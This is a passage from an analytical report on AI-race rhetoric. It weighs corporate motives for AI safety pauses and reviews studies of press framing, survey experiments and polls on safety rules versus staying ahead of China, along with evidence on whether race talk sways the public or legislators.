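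The support from other companies counts somewhat against this. By Karpf's account, Altman and Musk were behind, so they had less to gain from a slowdown that kept the companies in their current order. They might still have welcomed a pause by the leader or an end to an expensive contest. The staff's actions are harder to explain by self-interest. Coxon gained nothing obvious by resigning, and most of the employees who signed the July letter had more to lose from a slowdown than to gain.

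What a company gives up on its own is better evidence than what it asks everyone to do. Anthropic gave up something by delaying for six weeks, since its rivals kept working. But Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, to $98.85. The company had first sold them at $83. One morning's trading can have many causes, but nothing in the price suggests that investors thought the delay had hurt the business.

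A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, as the Army and Navy's missile forecasts showed. Whether a rule protects the public or the company that suggested it depends on the details. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, while an evaluator invited in by Anthropic has no such backing. A law with penalties would answer that objection, and Amodei did ask for a law in November. A company that only wanted to look responsible would have had less reason to ask for one, but it would also have known that Congress was unlikely to pass one soon.

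## Whether race talk changes opinion and debate

Talk of an AI race seems to change public opinion less than either its users or its critics expect. In the best-known experiment, an article urging Americans to stay ahead of China did not change their preferences. A narrower argument, that antitrust law could put American companies at a disadvantage to foreign ones, cut support for a stronger law by ten percentage points. There is much less evidence about the effect on officials, who have more influence than the public over most of the decisions in dispute.

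### Race talk in the press

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters and two American publications, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. They looked for a "competition frame", meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors. "Arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent" all counted.

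The number of articles with this frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most used the frame to explain the state of the world, while a growing share used it to call for change or criticised it. The Americans who used it to call for change came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. This fits Lewis's view that declarations are tools for getting something, although a publication for defence readers will naturally quote defence officials.

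CSET's frame is much broader than an arms race between states. Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021), in *RheFrameDetect*, used CSET's articles to train software to find the frame. One of their examples of a competition frame is a sentence about a Chinese company beating Facebook and IBM in speech-processing contests. Even with this broad definition, human readers found the frame in only 249 of the 3,496 Reuters articles that mentioned AI, or 7 per cent.

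Pairs of readers agreed on 97 per cent of the articles they both checked, but agreement would be high even by chance. Two people who each marked 7 per cent of the articles at random would agree about 87 per cent of the time, because both would leave most articles unmarked.

In a second study, *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI between 2012 and 2020, and 1,702 uses of the competition frame, or about 1.4 for every 100 AI articles. The frame was still more common than talk of killer robots, mass unemployment or an economic gold rush. It appeared 728 times in 2020 alone, but by then the press was writing so much about AI that this was only 1.3 per cent of that year's AI articles.

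This count probably missed most race talk. The software looked for a mention of AI within 20 characters of a word such as "rivalry" or "Sputnik". It would have missed the sentence "The two countries are in an arms race over who will build the best AI", because "arms race" is 30 characters away from "AI". When people read nearly 10,000 AI articles from the same database, they found race talk in 6.5 per cent, almost five times the software's share, though the two samples were not identical.

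The software also counted many uses that had little to do with China. Three press release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for 509 of the 1,702 uses. "Strategic advantage" was one of the search terms, so the count could include companies' announcements that their AI products gave customers a strategic advantage.

Depending on how researchers define race talk, they can find that it dominates the news or that it is rare. Imbrie and colleagues found 105 uses of the competition frame in the *New York Times* over nine years. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) applied a different text-analysis method to the same newspaper and found a competition frame in 3,957 of its 5,773 articles on AI from 2017 to 2019.

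### Race talk in Congress and industry

Comparisons within one study are safer, because the same method applies to everyone. Schiff also analysed Twitter messages about AI from the years before ChatGPT and the chip controls. Members of Congress used the competition frame in 187 of 1,477 messages, or 13 per cent, and the public used it in about 4 per cent. Competition was a minor theme even for members of Congress, who wrote about AI's ethical problems more than twice as often.

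Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) quotes Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, who told a hearing in January that talk of winning the AI race had become "commonplace". He worried that members kept repeating it without having a strategy.

Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, analysed 300,000 words from politicians, civil servants, companies, advocates, academics and the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Companies consistently described AI as a journey that is also a race, while advocates and academics used many different images. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House cited China just as consistently. A consistent message may be easier to remember, but it would take an experiment, rather than a count of words, to show whether it changed anyone's mind.

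### Zhang and Dafoe's experiment

In June 2018 the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The foundation Good Ventures and the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund paid for the research. Zhang and Dafoe registered their planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a striking result.

Everyone in the experiment first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Zhang and Dafoe then randomly assigned people to read nothing more or to read one of three short news articles:

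- A nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- An article about risks warned that the arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- An article about common humanity gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

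People then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both the statement supporting more military AI and the one supporting cooperation. Their answers were almost unrelated (the correlation was −0.05), so someone who wanted more military AI was about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation. Many voters don't see the two as opposites, though some politicians present them that way.

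Neither the nationalist article nor the one about common humanity had a detectable effect on either answer. Only the article about risks had a clear effect, lowering support for military investment.

The size of that effect is uncertain. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on this experiment, says that agreement fell "by 27%", but Zhang and Dafoe's summary says that the article "slightly decreases" support. A fall of 27 percentage points would be enormous, and even a fall of 27 per cent, from 50 per cent support to about 37 per cent, for example, would be large. The figure fits the word "slightly" best if it means a fall of about 0.27 points in the average answer on an agree–disagree scale. Saying that 27 per cent of Americans changed their minds is probably an exaggeration.

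The result may also be partly due to chance. Three articles and two statements gave six effects to test. If none of the articles had any effect, and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 26 per cent chance of at least one passing the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. Oddly, only one of the two articles warning of catastrophic war had an effect. Musk may have been more persuasive than Hawking, or the appeal to humanity may have distracted readers from the danger.

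A bigger limitation is that the comparison group also read about an arms race, so the experiment can't measure the effect of race talk itself. It tests only what further messages add once people have been told there is a race. Suppose the opening sentence about an arms race raised support for military AI from 40 to 50 per cent in every group, and the nationalist article added nothing. The experiment would find no effect, even though race talk had raised support by ten percentage points. Testing the race frame itself would require a group that read about AI without any mention of a race.

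A newer study, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents judged six military uses of AI that differed in how lethal they were and how much control humans kept. Those who thought AI beneficial were much more willing to support military uses. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive. Someone who fears AI in an enemy's hands may want their own army to have it. This result seems to conflict with the idea that frightening people about AI turns them against military AI, but the survey measured existing beliefs, whereas Zhang and Dafoe gave people something new to read.

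### Foreign competition and antitrust law

The best evidence that a competition argument can change minds comes from a study that does not mention AI. Brutger and Pond surveyed Americans in the summer of 2020 about the laws that restrict monopolies and large mergers (*International economic relations and American support for antitrust policy*, 2025). After they removed people who failed an attention check, 2,843 respondents remained.

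Everyone read a short description of the laws. The comparison group also read that the government often enforces them against large American companies. A second group read all of this and one more sentence, which said that some people think the laws limit the size of American companies and so put them at a disadvantage to foreign ones. That sentence is nearly the argument in Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate hearing, except that it doesn't mention China.

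In the comparison group, 58.7 per cent wanted stronger antitrust laws, compared with 48.5 per cent of those who read the extra sentence. The usual argument for antitrust laws, that they promote competition and make the economy more efficient, had no effect. Brutger and Pond had not registered their predictions in advance, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Telling Americans that the government often used antitrust laws against foreign companies did not clearly change overall support for antitrust, because support rose among the strongly nationalistic and fell among the least nationalistic. A speaker who says a policy will hurt foreigners may therefore gain some supporters and lose others.

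A single sentence about foreign competitors had a larger effect than Zhang and Dafoe's whole nationalist article. One possible reason is that most people have no firm view of antitrust law, so they may be easier to sway. Another is that the sentence named a specific drawback of a specific law, while the article repeated a general worry that everyone in the experiment had just read about. If the second reason matters most, "this bill will help China" should be more persuasive than "we must win the race", but the two experiments are too different to settle this.

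The ten-point drop probably overstates what a single advertisement can do. People answered right after reading the argument and saw no counterargument, such as that big companies can also use their power to crush American start-ups. In a real campaign, opponents respond and the audience forgets, though the campaign can also repeat its message for years. Brutger and Pond did not measure how long the effect lasted or how a counterargument would change it.

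### What the polls asked

Pollsters get different results depending on whether they ask about American leadership in AI alone or have people weigh it against something else. RAND, in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), and Pew Research Center, in *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), asked about leadership alone. The company Change Research made people choose between leadership and safety rules, in a poll described in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). AP-NORC, in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), asked people to rate several aims separately.

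| Poll | Who answered | What they rated or chose | Result | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | Importance of US leadership, from 0 to 10 | 37% chose 10; 72% chose 6 or more | RAND, from its income and donations |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Importance of US leadership | 43% extremely or very important | Pew Research Center |
| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules or the lead over China | Majority for stricter rules | No outside sponsor named |
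| AP-NORC, September 2026 | US adults | Importance of several aims for government | About 80% rate human control highly; just under half rate competing with China highly | Associated Press and NORC |

RAND called its result a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a race America must win, which overstates the answers. Fewer than four in ten people gave leadership the top score, which RAND had labelled critical to the national interest, and the question did not mention any trade-offs. Pew's 43 per cent looks lower than RAND's 72 per cent, but another 34 per cent told Pew that leadership was somewhat important, which brings the total to 77 per cent. Whether "most Americans want to win" therefore depends on which answers the pollster counts.

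Gallup asked both kinds of question in one survey. 79 per cent of respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but most also preferred to keep rules for safety and security even if AI developed more slowly. A person can hold both views consistently. Someone who rates the importance of American leadership 8 out of 10 and safety 9 would appear enthusiastic about the race in RAND's poll and supportive of regulation in Change Research's. In a 2025 poll, Change Research also found majorities for keeping the American lead, slowing China's AI and adopting stricter rules at home.

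Answers to the forced choice also depend on how the pollster describes what a country would give up. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. Respondents may think a country can adopt "stricter rules" without losing much, while a question about slowing down makes the loss explicit. Politico published the poll three days after Trump rejected a slowdown, so some of his voters may have adopted his position.

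Every question of this kind is also worded as if the country must choose between safety rules and staying ahead of China, which opponents of regulation claim and supporters often deny. A voter who picks safety rules "even if" China takes the lead may not believe the rules would have that effect.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much wording can matter. The institute, which favours stricter AI rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 per cent, for testing the most capable models for national security, to 78 per cent, for mandatory standards instead of no regulation. The 78 per cent question described the standards favourably, as a way to stop people from making bioweapons, and the alternative as making users responsible for anything illegal.

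Republicans were nine percentage points more likely than Democrats to support the national security tests, although the parties hardly differed on a formal review before release. People who want oversight can therefore appeal to national security too. The institute also found that only 16 per cent favoured barring states from regulating AI, which supporters of preemption had justified as a way to beat China.

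Some sponsors had an interest in the answers. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents actors, musicians and writers who want copyright protection from AI companies. The poll found that copyright protection was more popular than leading China. Gallup (2026) runs its AI surveys with a group that has the opposite interest, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to help America stay ahead. Both kinds of poll found that people want safety rules, which makes that finding more believable.

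### Who people think is ahead

Many Americans believe their country is losing the AI race. In Pew's poll, 36 per cent said China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent said the United States was, and 33 per cent weren't sure. Both Republicans and Democrats were more likely to name China than the United States. American companies had the best models at the time, so public opinion was closer to the claims of the most alarmed politicians than to the evidence.

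The belief that China is strong in AI research dates back to at least 2018, so race talk may not be its cause. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey that year, 52 per cent of people asked about China rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, while 46 per cent of those asked about the United States said the same of American research. People might have got this impression of China from politicians, from news about Chinese factories, or from using TikTok. To separate these causes, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question before and after a burst of race talk.

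This belief might also explain why the nationalist article in 2018 had so little effect. Telling people that China is catching up is unlikely to alarm them much if they think it has already caught up.

Accusing the other side of losing the race has not given either party a clear advantage on AI. In an early 2026 NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, cited by Roll Call, 20 per cent thought Republicans would handle AI well, 19 per cent thought Democrats would and 33 per cent thought neither would. That October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Because 64 per cent also thought AI was developing too fast, much of that disapproval probably comes from people who want more caution rather than a faster race.

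### Whether officials are persuaded

Legislators may respond differently from the public, because they hear from lobbyists and have staff to check claims. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to test legislators' responses by emailing more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the rest only described the think tank. The stories and expert information presented AI as either a matter of technological competition or an ethical problem. According to a summary in The Living Library, one story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error.

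The researchers counted how many offices clicked on a link or signed up for an online seminar. Stories raised that number by 34 per cent compared with the plain description, and expert information raised it by 28 per cent. These increases are relative, so if 3 in 100 offices would have responded to the plain email, about 4 would have responded to a story. Emphasising competition worked as well as emphasising ethics, which is the best evidence against the idea that officials pay attention to AI only when someone mentions China.

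This result is still evidence about attention rather than persuasion. An aide may have opened the email, and a click doesn't show that a legislator agreed with it or voted differently. State legislators also don't control the Pentagon's budget or chip exports, where an argument about China might matter more.

Schiff's study of Twitter tested whether the public's messages about AI tended to come before similar ones from Congress. They did when the public discussed AI in general or its economic benefits, but not when it discussed international competition. So there is no sign that members of Congress picked up race talk from the public. They may have got it from companies, officials or one another. Schiff also warns that the method provides only limited evidence about causes, since both groups could have been reacting to the same news.

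None of these methods can distinguish an official whom the race argument has convinced from one who merely finds it useful. Robert Cooper's private doubts about the Japanese threat are known only because he told historians about them years later.

The policies officials ask for can suggest whether the AI race shaped their position. Roll Call reported that Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, told a hearing that America was close to losing the race because China was building coal-fired power plants, and argued for more coal at home. Kentucky is a coal state, so Barr had a reason to want this whatever he thought about AI. In the same committee, the Democrat Gregory Meeks cited the race as a reason to oppose Trump's chip exports, a position that also suited his party.

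The Republicans who defied Trump over chip sales in January 2026 had no such partisan motive, but even their votes can't show whether talk of a race persuaded them or they already distrusted China. Researchers could learn more by briefing randomly chosen congressional offices on the race, then comparing the bills they sponsor and the votes they cast with those of offices that weren't briefed.
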